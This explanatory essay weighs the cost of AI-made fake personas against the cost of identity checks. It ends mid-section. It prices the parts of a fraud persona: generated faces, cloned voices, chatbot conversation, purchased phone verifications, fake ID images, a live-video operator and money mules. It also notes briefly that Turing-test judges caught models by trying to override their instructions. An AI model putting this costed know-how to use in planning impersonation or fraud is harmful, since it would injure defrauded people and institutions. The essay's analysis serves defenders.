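# Does the cost gap between faking people and verifying them favor impersonators or defenders?

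## What does it mean for the cost gap to favor one side?

Online identity verification means deciding whether a user is who or what they appear to be. It includes the distorted-letter puzzle on a sign-up page, the selfie a bank asks for before it opens an account, and an employer's video call with a job candidate. People have always cheated these checks, using borrowed passports, hired helpers and invented names. AI made cheating cheaper in the 2020s as it became able to produce faces, voices, documents and conversation that pass for a person's.

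A *synthetic persona* is a person presented online whose face, voice, documents or conversation are wholly or partly machine-made. An *impersonator* is anyone who uses one to pass as someone they are not, or as many people at once. The *defender* is whoever must decide whether the persona is real, such as a bank, a forum moderator, or a father who gets a call in his daughter's voice asking for money.

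The common argument that impersonators are winning rests on the premise that faking has become far cheaper and checking has not. That premise looks broadly right, but the conclusion depends on what "winning" means, and the obvious meanings can give opposite answers about the same service. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) makes a typical version of the argument, that the balance between trust and verification shifts once synthetic content and identities are cheap, fast and scalable. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to research papers, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends it to the whole economy by sorting tasks according to what they cost to automate and to verify. Distinguishing the meanings of "winning" requires some terms and two short formulas.

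### What a service may need to know

Sometimes a service only needs to know that a user is human, as when a ticket seller wants to keep out scripts. The traditional tool for this is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for computers.

A poll or a free trial needs a different check, that each person has only one account, because one human with forty accounts can pass forty tests of humanity. Security researchers call it a *Sybil attack* when one party operates many identities in a system that counts each as a separate participant.

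Before a bank releases savings, it needs to know that the user is a particular person. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's standard for identity checks, separates this into several requirements: the claimed identity must correspond to a single, unique individual, the documents must be genuine, the details must be accurate, and the applicant must be the true owner of the documents. A thief who presents someone else's genuine, accurate passport meets all of these requirements except the last.

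Finally, a service may need to check only an attribute, such as age or a nursing license. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency that issued the guidelines, uses "derived attribute value" for a statement like "older than 18" that does not disclose the date of birth.

Each of these facts can be verified without verifying all the others. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital pass that shows its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. Because the issuer gives each person at most one, the pass would establish humanity and uniqueness without revealing a name. Adler and colleagues also worry that institutions under pressure from fakes will demand full identification where much less would do, and that honest users will lose privacy as a result.

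They propose a kind of *credential*, a digitally signed statement about a person that a trusted body issues and others can check mathematically, without judging anyone's appearance. *Proof of personhood* is any credential or procedure that shows an account belongs to one human who holds no other account, without necessarily revealing who that person is.

Most services still judge appearance. In *remote onboarding*, a customer opens an account online by sending identity documents and usually a selfie. In finance, this is part of the "know your customer" (KYC) checks that regulators require. The selfie step normally includes a *liveness check*, which tests whether the camera is capturing a live person at that moment. Voice systems have an equivalent for the microphone. An impersonator can attack the check by holding a photo, mask or screen up to a real camera (a *presentation attack*) or by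 bypassing the camera and feeding false video or images into the verification system (an *injection attack*).

Every such check makes two kinds of error. The *missed-attack rate* (APCER in the liveness standards) is the share of attacks it accepts as genuine. The *false-rejection rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it turns away. A defender can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise.

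### Copying a person and inventing one

A synthetic persona may depict a real person or an invented one, and the economics differ. To copy a real person, the impersonator needs material from that person and a reason to pick them, usually their money or their authority over someone else's. Defenders can compare the fake with a real photograph on file, and the victim may notice and complain. An invented person has no victim to complain and no old photograph to contradict the new one, but also has no credit history, colleagues or passport unless the impersonator fakes those too.

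The terms for faked people are not yet standard. NIST uses "synthetic identity fraud" for combining personal information to fabricate a person, whether or not AI is involved. Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, uses "deepfake" only for media that manipulate something about a real person. It classifies wholly AI-generated faces separately, but notes that other people call both deepfakes. In September 2026, *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reported on a new taxonomy from Persona and the University at Buffalo meant to give the industry a common language.

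Not every fake face comes from AI. In its report for the first half of 2026, Persona analyzed over 27 million fraudulent selfies and found AI-generated content in nearly one in four. Most of the attempts were simple presentation attacks, and even attackers who injected video used footage of real people more often than AI selfies. The figures cover only fraud that Persona identified, so they omit fakes good enough to escape notice. Still, they suggest that impersonators use the cheapest method that works, which isn't necessarily the most advanced one available.

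### What a successful fake costs

Suppose an impersonator spends F once, on software or equipment or on learning how a bank's app behaves, and then c on every attempt. After n attempts the bill is F + nc. If the service accepts a share p of them, np fakes get through. Dividing the bill by the successes gives

**Cost per successful fake = (c + F/n) / p**

The attack pays when V, the gain from one accepted fake, exceeds this.

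V is smaller than it looks. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) explains that an attack is profitable only if the average gain over all attempts, failures included, exceeds the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. That last step is often the hard part. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password also needs "mules", people who accept the reversible transfer and send on an irreversible one. Each mule can be used only once or twice, and even a flawless synthetic face doesn't ease the shortage of them.

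Wang, Zhu and colleagues priced CAPTCHA solving this way in *COGNITION* (2025), multiplying the cost of one call to an AI model by the expected number of calls, 1/p. With the models of 2025, puzzles that only required recognizing something cost less than ten cents per solve. Puzzles that required exact clicking or counting cost ten to a hundred times more, because the models failed more often and used more computation on each try. Newer models have probably mastered some of these since. Human solving services charged roughly half a cent to two cents per puzzle. So for the harder puzzles, the relevant c was the price of a human solve, and making the puzzles still harder for AI would not have raised it.

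Limiting retries per session does not change the average number of tries per success. If tries are independent, each succeeds with probability p, and a session allows k of them, the chance of getting through in a session is 1 − (1 − p)^k and the average number of tries used is that chance divided by p. The average is therefore 1/p tries per success, whatever k is. The limit matters when a new session requires something extra, such as another phone number, or when a run of failures alerts the service.

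*Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) shows how much the F/n term once mattered. It considered a hypothetical program that cost $10,000 to write and solved a new type of CAPTCHA 30% of the time. Human workers would solve the same puzzles for 50 cents per thousand, so the program had to run more than 65 million times before it became cheaper, and sites could change their puzzles well before that. The paper concluded that software solvers were a niche product. That conclusion no longer holds, because a general-purpose model needs no new program for each new puzzle. F has therefore fallen to almost nothing, and the defender gains much less by changing the puzzle.

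An impersonator can also spread fixed costs across several identities. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) use prices from 2013–2014 and find that when one phone number verifies several accounts, a defender who assumes one number per account overestimates the impersonator's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

AI also changes which costs are fixed. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* distinguished attacks whose total cost barely rises with the number of targets, like spam, from attacks that need work on each target. It put labor-intensive persuasion in the second class because a person had to hold the conversation. A model that holds the conversation shrinks that part of c, but picking a rich target and collecting the money may still take work each time.

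### What a genuine user costs

The defender's side has three terms:

**Cost per genuine user = v + rL + apH**

The price of each check is v, the false-rejection rate is r, and the loss from turning away an honest user is L, which includes lost business and whatever the user suffers by going without. The number of fake attempts per genuine user is a, and the harm from each fake that gets in is H. Strictly, the service also pays to check the fakes, which adds av. That is negligible while fakes are rare but becomes the main expense if they outnumber real users.

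The acceptance chance p, which appears in both formulas, is the chance that an attack impersonators actually send passes all of the service's checks, including document inspection and device checks. It is not quite the same as the missed-attack rate, which a laboratory measures for one check against a chosen set of attacks.

The defender's formula, however, does not include the impersonator's cost c. Cheaper fakes therefore harm honest users only if impersonators make more attempts, which raises a, or spend the savings on better fakes, which raises p.

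### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, F is zero, L is $50, and an accepted fake is worth $150 to the impersonator.

| | c | p | Cost per successful fake | r | Cost of false rejections per genuine user (rL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap fakes | $20 | 5% | $400 | 2% | $1.00 |
| After cheap fakes, same check | $2 | 5% | $40 | 2% | $1.00 |
| After cheap fakes, stricter check | $2 | 0.5% | $400 | 5% | $2.50 |

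If each success costs $400 and gains $150, the attack loses money. When c falls to $2, each success costs $40 and the attacker makes a profit of $110. If the service then adopts a stricter check that accepts one fake in 200 instead of one in 20, the cost per success returns to $400 and the attack is unprofitable again.

The impersonators are back where they started, but the stricter check turns away 5% of honest users instead of 2%, which adds $1.50 in costs per genuine user. For a service with a million sign-ups, that is $1.5 million and 30,000 more people wrongly refused.

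If the number of attempts stayed the same, the stricter check would save 4.5% of aH, so it would break even when aH is about $33. With a harm of $1,000 per accepted fake, that means one fake attempt for every 30 genuine users. With a harm of $20, as for a spam account, it means five fake attempts for every three genuine users. A bank might therefore tighten its check under an attack that a discussion site would do better to tolerate.

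The $1.50 figure depends entirely on the assumption that p falls only if r rises. A better check that cut p to 0.5% for an extra 30 cents, while leaving r at 2%, would restore the $400 for a fifth of the price. Measurements of real checks are needed to show how much reducing one error increases the other.

### Why the ratio of the two prices settles little

If a fake selfie costs ten cents and a check costs a dollar, the ratio is ten to one in the impersonator's favor. At that same ratio, an attack can make or lose money, depending on how often fakes are accepted and what an account is worth. At a bank whose whole process accepts one such fake in 2,000, each success costs $200, so the attack loses money if the account is worth $100 to a fraudster. On a forum that accepts half of them, each success costs 20 cents, so the attack makes money if the account is worth a dollar.

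The cost gap can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a careful copy of a finance director's voice and face costs $50 per attempt, while a check costs ten cents. The fake costs 500 times as much as the check. But if one attempt in ten succeeds, each success costs the impersonator $500 on average, and the wire transfer at stake may be worth $20,000.

The impersonator also pays only per attempt, while the defender imposes the check on everyone, including the honest users who make up nearly all of the total. Herley (2009) calculates in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that if an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up, a precaution that takes every user more than about one second a day wastes more time than it saves. He was writing about passwords and warnings, but the same arithmetic applies to an extra minute of selfie-taking, though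 most people do that once per account rather than daily.

The raw ratio deserves the attention it gets only when the capacity to check is limited. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* states that filtering lasts only while the cost of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the community's capacity. Automated checks that cost cents each can handle a flood of fakes if someone pays for them. But a volunteer moderator or a journal referee has a fixed number of hours, so if fakes become much cheaper to make, there may be more than they have time to check, even if they would have caught every one.

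### Three readings of "favors"

In the simplest sense, **cheaper per unit**, the gap favors the side that spends less on a single attempt or check. Most headlines about the price of deepfakes use this sense, but for the reasons just given, it predicts little on its own.

A better reading is **profitable at the margin**, meaning that the gap favors impersonators if their next attempt, against the defenses now in place, earns more than it costs. This is the economists' view of computer crime, and it explains why so many possible attacks never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of pets. Knowing a dog's name may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than it yields. On this reading, a check is a price the attacker pays to get through. *CAPTCHAs*, a chapter of the CS 161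 computer security textbook, says the puzzle no longer separates humans from bots, since it also admits "a bot willing to spend a fraction of a penny."

A check can be enough even if it only makes impersonators pay to pass. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that at 2010 prices, a spammer who paid to get past the CAPTCHA on a free email account had to send about 100 messages to break even. The provider could therefore make spamming unprofitable with an imperfect CAPTCHA, as long as it noticed the spam before the hundredth message. This defense lowers V without changing p.

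Marginal profit is an incomplete measure for two reasons. First, some impersonators do not want money. An agency that runs fake citizens to sway a debate can pay $400 for an account that would never earn it back. Second, the attacker's gain is a poor measure of the harm to everyone else. Herley cites a campaign of 350 million spam messages that produced $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, the recipients lost time worth about $28,000, ten times what the spammer took in.

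The remaining reading is **lower total cost to honest users**. This total is v + rL + apH, which combines money, refusals and harm, when the defender uses the best check available. A change in technology favors impersonators if it raises the total and defenders if it lowers it. Who pays first does not matter much here. For example, a bank that refunds defrauded customers recovers at least some of the money through fees.

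This measure can disagree with marginal profit in either direction. In the worked example, the stricter check made the attack unprofitable again, which is a draw by marginal profit, but left each genuine user $1.50 worse off. Conversely, suppose automation cuts the price of a check from $2.00 to $0.50 but lets through enough extra fakes to raise apH from $0.10 to $0.60. Impersonators benefit because more attacks succeed, but each honest user is still $1.00 better off.

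### When an institution is viable

An institution is *viable* when its benefit to honest users still exceeds the cost per genuine user and they accept the inconvenience. The forecast to 2030 uses this test and judges which side the cost gap favors by the total cost to honest users. It treats unit prices and marginal profits as evidence about c, a and p.

The clause about inconvenience is there because people put off by a check leave without weighing its costs against its benefits. Motoyama and colleagues quote earlier researchers who found, on anecdotal evidence, that even fairly simple challenges can drive away a substantial number of potential customers. A check whose calculated benefits exceed its cost may still leave a service with few users if people find a face scan intrusive or have no passport to show.

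An institution's viability depends as much on its benefit to users as on the fakes. If cheaper fakes add $1.50 per user in costs, a bank account that its owner would pay $200 a year to keep remains viable, but a comment page worth a few cents to each reader does not. An institution can also stop being viable without closing. A survey panel in which a third of the respondents are machines keeps collecting answers and paying for them, and its customers may not find out for some time.

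## What does it cost to produce a convincing synthetic persona?

An impersonator assembles a synthetic persona from parts and pays for each separately. A persona that posts political comments needs little more than text, a photograph and a phone number. One that opens a bank account also needs an identity document, a face that moves on request and somewhere to send the money. AI has made text, audio and images very cheap to produce. The other parts depend on SIM cards, elapsed time and cooperative people, and AI has lowered their price much less.

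Price means little without quality, and the most direct measure of quality is how often people mistake the fake for the real thing.

### Text conversation

In the classic Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games of up to five minutes with 126 students and 158 paid online participants. Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model given a character to play, as the human 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with the same character, won 56% of its games. Without the character, the two models won only 36% and 38%. Much of their success therefore came from a few paragraphs of instructions, which cost almost nothing.

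Judges mostly made small talk, which worked badly. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions, which few people would do to a stranger who might be real.

Judges do not seem to do much better at spotting the machine in a less widely spoken language. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the exercise in Finnish, on the expectation that language and local culture would trip up the model. Over 36 games, the final verdict was right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, which is too few games to rule out some skill among the judges. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used written group discussions, participants identified the human discussion 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge. None of these judges spent weeks talking to the machine, as the victim of a romance scam might.

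Developers charge per token (a word or piece of a word), so the price of such a conversation can be estimated by counting tokens. Suppose a chat has 200 messages of 30 tokens each, half of them from the model. Before each of its 100 replies, the model processes the conversation so far plus a page of instructions, about 4,000 tokens on average. In total, it processes about 400,000 tokens and generates 3,000.

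This chat would have cost $12.18 at GPT-4's launch price in March 2023, which was $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. A scam worker who needed two hours for it at $5 an hour would have cost slightly less. By late 2024, companies hosting Llama 3.1 405B charged roughly $3 per million tokens, which lowers the cost of the chat to $1.21. The two models are comparable at passing for human. In an earlier and easier version of the test, with one partner at a time, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. The price for roughly the same quality therefore fell about tenfold in under two years. It has probably fallen further since, so $1.21 is a cautious estimate for late 2026.

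The best model can still be expensive. GPT-4.5 would have cost about $30 for the same chat at its 2025 list price. An impersonator has little reason to pay that if the cheaper model is good enough.

### Voice

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, report that the man who made the recording was paid $150 and that the cloning service he used started at $5 a month. Most of the $150 evidently paid for his time.

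Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers and tested the clones on 604 listeners. One group heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people who sounded similar, the typical listener said yes to 11% of pairs. The other group heard single clips and judged whether each was real. They identified 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the real voices as real, where guessing would give 50%.

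*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. The 50 listeners labeled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a parallel experiment with AI voices that did not copy anyone in particular, listeners labeled 41% of the AI voices and 81% of the real ones as human. Cloned voices were therefore more convincing than invented ones, at least with the tools of October 2024.

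In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played clones from the same set to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who were right 54% of the time. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right. Brief training does not seem to help. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that it changed listeners' brain responses but not their ability to tell AI speech from human speech.

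Earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues review found detection accuracy of 70% to 80%, but they did not use the best commercial voices. Some of the apparent decline since then may therefore reflect researchers using better tools. In 2024, $5 a month already bought a voice that most listeners could not reliably recognize as fake.

These results are for recordings. A live phone call is harder because the machine must also listen, react and time its replies. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,968 judgments from 397 people, who listened to short spoken dialogues and decided whether one of the speakers was human. Listeners judged nine AI voice systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people 87% of the time in English. The systems made sense but sounded too regular, with few hesitations and flat emotion. The data end in September 2025 and nobody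 had built these assistants to deceive, so purpose-built systems in late 2026 may well do better. A convincing live call with the tools tested still needed a human operator, whose labor costs far more than the synthetic voice.

### Still faces

A convincing still face was already close to free in 2020. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five image generators. Untrained participants who saw one image at a time answered correctly about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a freely available generator from 2020. They were right 75% to 82% of the time for images made through OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and nearly 90% of the time for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a downloadable model from 2024. The newer images often looked too polished, while the older generator's flaws were small and local.

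These images were unselected, however, and an impersonator can discard the bad ones. Participants did far worse in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, recognizing faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic only 20% of the time. In the largest study summarized in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, by contrast, 50,444 people made about 750,000 judgments and correctly identified 76% of synthetic photographs. That set included full-length and group pictures, which are easier to recognize as synthetic than portraits. The choice of pictures seems to affect detection at least as much as the year of the generator.

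Newer models generate images from a description, whereas StyleGAN2 gave the user no way to specify what the face or picture should look like. This matters for a persona that needs a holiday photo as well as a portrait. Commercial models cost roughly 2 to 20 cents an image in 2025, and the only expense of running a downloadable model is computing time.

Training does help with faces. After a lesson on the flaws typical of GPT-5 images, Guo and colleagues' participants improved from 82% to 94%, and a follow-up of 342 people across all the generators found no significant decline after five months. But even against trained viewers, a successful fake can cost less than a dollar. If a viewer accepts 6% of fakes and each fake costs 5 cents, the average cost per success is 83 cents.

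### Video and documents

Results for recorded video are similar to those for voices. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made by the leading video generators of late 2025. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or generated 62.5% of the time. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found an average accuracy of 60% among 87 people. Viewers recognized 79% of the fake clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a text description.

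Neither study focused specifically on faces. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were just as confident about the fakes as about the real videos.

Almost all of these experiments told participants to expect fakes. Ivory and colleagues point out that people with no reason to suspect a fake probably do worse, since even participants who had been warned tended to answer "real".

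For a bank's selfie check or a job interview, the video has to respond live. The software can cost little or nothing, so the main expenses are a computer with a good graphics card, perhaps $1,500, and the operator's time. The software and computer prices are estimates. An impersonator can spread the cost of the computer over many attempts, but each attempt takes more of the operator's time unless a model can also handle the conversation.

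The news site 404 Media reported in February 2024 on a service that sold generated pictures of identity cards for $15 each. General image models have since become much better at rendering small print, so the cost of such a picture has probably fallen towards that of any other generated image. But a picture does not create a matching entry in a government register or a valid digital signature on a passport's chip. To pass a check of either, an impersonator still needs a real person's identity and perhaps the physical document.

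### Phone numbers and the Cambridge index

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, on the theory that phone numbers are harder to get in bulk than email addresses. Email addresses are cheap. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) quotes earlier prices of 0.4 to 3 cents for a webmail account. Vendors also sell phone codes, using thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers to receive them on customers' behalf and charging for each code.

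*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. It is the best available price series for any part of a synthetic persona.

The team identified seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. COTSI's *Methodology* says that a script collects prices and available stock from vendors that publish both and sell verifications of comparable quality. It mentions five such vendors, while the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* says that the index uses four at a time, with others in reserve. Each average gives more weight to prices with more stock. The index therefore reflects asking prices, weighted towards the most plentiful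 phone numbers, which may include ones that careful buyers avoid.

Between 25 July 2024 and 27 July 2025, the average verification cost:

| Country of the phone number | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy one. If they are right, a government can make fake accounts more expensive by regulating SIM cards, regardless of progress in AI. But if a platform accepts phone numbers from any country, impersonators can register with numbers from wherever they are cheapest.

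Prices also vary by platform. The global average was 8 cents for Meta, Grindr and Shopify, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 cents for Amazon, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The gap is also wide within a single country. A US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's authors, thought stricter vetting by the messaging apps might explain the gap.

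The researchers also bought some verifications to test them. For US Facebook accounts, those from one large provider worked 21% of the time and those from another over 90%, largely because some vendors use virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognize, while others use physical SIM cards. An impersonator's average cost per working account is the advertised price c divided by the success rate p, so at equal prices, a working account from the first provider would cost more than four times as much.

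The team also used the index to study prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the team found no such link on platforms like Facebook and Instagram. They attribute the difference to the messaging apps displaying the phone number, which means an influence campaign needs local ones. On Facebook, an account registered in one country can post about another country's election without anyone noticing. It is plausible that political demand drives the price rises, but the evidence is indirect. An increase of 15% of a dollar will not deter a campaign, so the rise is more useful to people watching for campaigns than as a defense.

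Supply can change quickly. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors had suspended Russian numbers by September 2025, so buyers can no longer get them for 8 cents. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025.

On 23 December 2025, a Malaysian number cost 40 cents on average, according to a Malaysiakini article reposted by the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2025). Prices ranged from 5 cents for X to $1.42 for WhatsApp, with Facebook at 18 cents and Telegram at 66 cents. As in the earlier averages, numbers for the messaging apps cost several times as much as those for X or Facebook.

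### An account with a past

A new account with no friends and no history looks suspicious, and AI can only partly fix that. A model can write a year of posts for a few cents, and other fake accounts can pose as its friends. COTSI's methodology page cites research from 2022–23 in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Comments cost far more than likes, presumably because a person had to write them, and a language model removes most of that difference.

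An impersonator who wants a five-year-old account has to buy one or wait five years. Waiting costs little per account because a thousand accounts can age at the same time, though the platform may delete many of them before then.

Impersonators can also buy existing accounts. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one marketplace, with asking prices totaling $366.7 million. The average of over $14,000 is inflated by a few sellers asking more than $1 million. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed amount are a better guide to cost. They totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each. Buyers at that price are paying for an audience as well as for age, so an old account without an audience should cost much less. Still, an order for a thousand accounts with real followings would equal most of the marketplace's disclosed sales.

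### Getting the money out

A thief using a synthetic persona needs a way to collect the money, usually a money mule who passes it on. Mules often take a share of the proceeds, so there is no single price. AI may help to recruit them, such as by writing fake job advertisements. But each mule still lasts for only a transfer or two, and presumably wants to be paid for the risk of arrest.

A persona built to persuade doesn't require this expense, which is probably the most important economic difference between fake citizens and fake customers.

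### What has become cheaper

The price of phone verification has fallen much less than the price of a text conversation, which dropped tenfold. Maleki and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found codes for Google accounts selling at $140 per thousand, or 14 cents each. In December 2025, verifying a Google account with a Malaysian number cost 5 cents. The price fell by almost two-thirds, but this took more than a decade, and the country of the number may account for some of the difference.

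If anything, small tasks done by people have become more expensive. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) puts the price of having people solve CAPTCHAs at $1 to $4 per thousand, up from 50 cents in 2010. The puzzles are harder now, and general wages have risen.

### One persona and a thousand

The table prices an invented American persona in two stages. The first six rows cover an account that can chat, send voice messages and show photographs. The rest cover what it needs to attempt to open a bank account by video and move money. Every row is an estimate except the phone number, which uses the COTSI average to July 2025. The voice and email estimates are based on published prices, and the document estimate is based on the 2024 report. The payout route figure is an assumption. The phone row covers one platform, and reusing a number across several would lower the cost per account.

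| Part | One persona | A thousand | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text conversation | $1.20 | $1,200 | Late-2024 model price |
| Voice | $5.00 | $250 | One $5 subscription serves 20 personas |
| Five photographs | $0.20 | $200 | 4 cents each |
| Phone verification | $0.26 | $260 | US average |
| Email address | $0.03 | $30 | Top of the quoted range |
| Setup and supervision | $20 | $1,000 | 1 hour or 50 hours, at $20 |
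| **Chatting persona** | **$27** | **$2,940** | |
| Document image | $15 | $15,000 | 2024 price, no bulk discount |
| Computer for live video | $1,500 | $1,500 | Shared by all personas |
| Operator on camera | $10 | $10,000 | Half an hour each, at $20 an hour |
| Payout route | $200 | $200,000 | One per persona |
| **Persona that can steal** | **$1,752** | **$229,440** | |

In bulk, the chatting persona costs about $3. More than half of that goes to text, voice and pictures, so further falls in AI prices would still noticeably reduce the total. The $3 excludes an aged account, which could easily cost more than everything else in this stage combined.

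A synthetic persona that can steal money costs about $229 at bulk prices, and the payout route accounts for 87% of that. If text, voice and photographs became free, the total would fall by less than 1%. Replacing the human on camera with a machine would reduce it by about 4%.

The thief needs a payout route only for attempts that succeed, though, and without one each attempt costs about $29. If the bank accepts one fake in twenty, as in the earlier worked example, the thief spends $589 on attempts for each success and $200 to collect, or $789 in all. Most of the $589 goes to the document and the operator's time. If the bank accepted half of the fakes, the attempts would cost only $59 per success, and the supply of mules would be the main limit on the business.

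## What does it cost to verify a real person?

At late 2026 list prices, a bank pays $0.33 to $1.50 to check a document photo and a selfie, while an impersonator spends about $29 on each attempt to pass. But most of the people a bank checks are honest, and turning some of them away can easily cost more than the checks.

### Phone codes and database lookups

The cheapest common check is a code sent by text message, which shows only that the user can receive messages at that number. Twilio, which sends such codes for other businesses, charged 5 cents per successful verification in October 2026, plus 0.83 cents for each message to a US phone, whether or not the user entered the code. Plivo, a competitor, advertised the same check for about half a cent in May 2026 because it charged only for the message.

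Unusually, an impersonator pays more here than the verifier does, since a US number for one verification cost 26 cents on average. But that price deters only people for whom the account is worth less.

A database lookup checks the details a user types against official or commercial records. The US government runs a lookup service for financial institutions that reports whether a name, date of birth and Social Security number match its files and whether the holder has died. The Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* lists annual fees from $5,100 for up to 10,000 lookups to $5.88 million for up to 200 million. A subscriber that used its whole allowance would pay 51 cents per lookup in the lowest tier and 3 cents in the highest. In August 2026, *The easiest way to verify identities*, from the payments company Stripe, listed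 a similar lookup at 50 cents.

A lookup can catch an invented person who has no record, but not a thief who types in someone else's details. The Social Security Administration says an older version of its service, which costs $2.25 per lookup, "does not verify an individual's identity."

### Document photos and selfies

Most remote onboarding adds a document photo and a selfie to connect the details to a person. Software inspects the document, runs a liveness check and compares the two faces. Stripe charged $1.50 for this in August 2026. Didit, another vendor, listed it at 33 cents in November: 15 cents for the document, 10 for the liveness check, 5 for the face comparison and 3 for analyzing the device and internet address.

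Veriff's *Plans & Pricing* advertises an average decision time of six seconds, but the user takes longer, perhaps three minutes, to find the document and photograph it legibly. At $20 an hour, an honest user's three minutes are worth $1, which may be about as much as the service pays in fees.

Large customers negotiate their own prices, which rarely become public. When GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, asked four commercial identity companies about pricing, all four declined to answer. An exception is Login.gov, a shared sign-in service that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for US government agencies. From July 2024, it charged agencies $3 per active user in the year of the identity check and $1 in each of the next four years. These prices may have been below the true cost, because GSA was covering some of the cost of identity checks from its $187 million in funding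 from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to pilot face matching technology this summer for Login* (2024).

### Chips, video calls and visits

A modern passport has a chip that holds the owner's photo and details, digitally signed by the issuing government. A phone can read the chip and software can verify the signature, but the service must still check that the user is the person in the photo. Stripe's price list has no separate item for chip reading. Checking a chip takes very little computing, so a chip check with a selfie probably costs about as much as a document photo with a selfie. However, the user needs a passport with a chip and a phone that can read it.

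In a supervised video call, a trained agent inspects the applicant and the document live. GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a private company, ID.me, which offers taxpayers a selfie check or a video call. Public prices for such calls are hard to find. If an agent costs $30 an hour including overheads, a 15-minute call costs $7.50, five times Stripe's price for a selfie check.

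FedScoop reports that the IRS committed $234.7 million to ID.me licenses and support between June 2021 and April 2025. Taxpayers used the applications protected by ID.me more than 150 million times over most of that period, so the IRS spent roughly $1.56 per visit. The cost per verified person was presumably higher, because many people came back after verifying once.

Login.gov users can also verify at a post office. They enter their details online and receive a barcode, then a clerk checks their document and compares its photo with their face. The July 2024 price schedule has no separate charge for this, although ten minutes of a clerk's time might cost $5. An impersonator has to send a real person with a physical document, and the police can arrest that person.

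All the times in the table are estimates, as are the prices in the last three rows. The service usually pays the fee and recovers it from customers or taxpayers.

| Check | What it shows | Price | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | User controls a phone number | $0.005–$0.06 | Under a minute |
| Database lookup | Details match a real record | $0.03–$0.51 | Seconds |
| Document photo and selfie | User matches the photo on a document that looks genuine | $0.33–$1.50 | 3 minutes |
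| Passport chip and selfie | User matches the photo on a genuine passport | About $1.50 | 3 minutes |
| Supervised video | Agent accepts the face and document on screen | $7.50 | 15 minutes, plus waiting |
| Visit in person | Clerk accepts the person and physical document | $5 | An hour with travel |

### What the US standard requires

The 2025 US guidelines (Temoshok et al.) define three identity assurance levels (IALs). Federal agencies must follow the guidelines, and many companies do so voluntarily.

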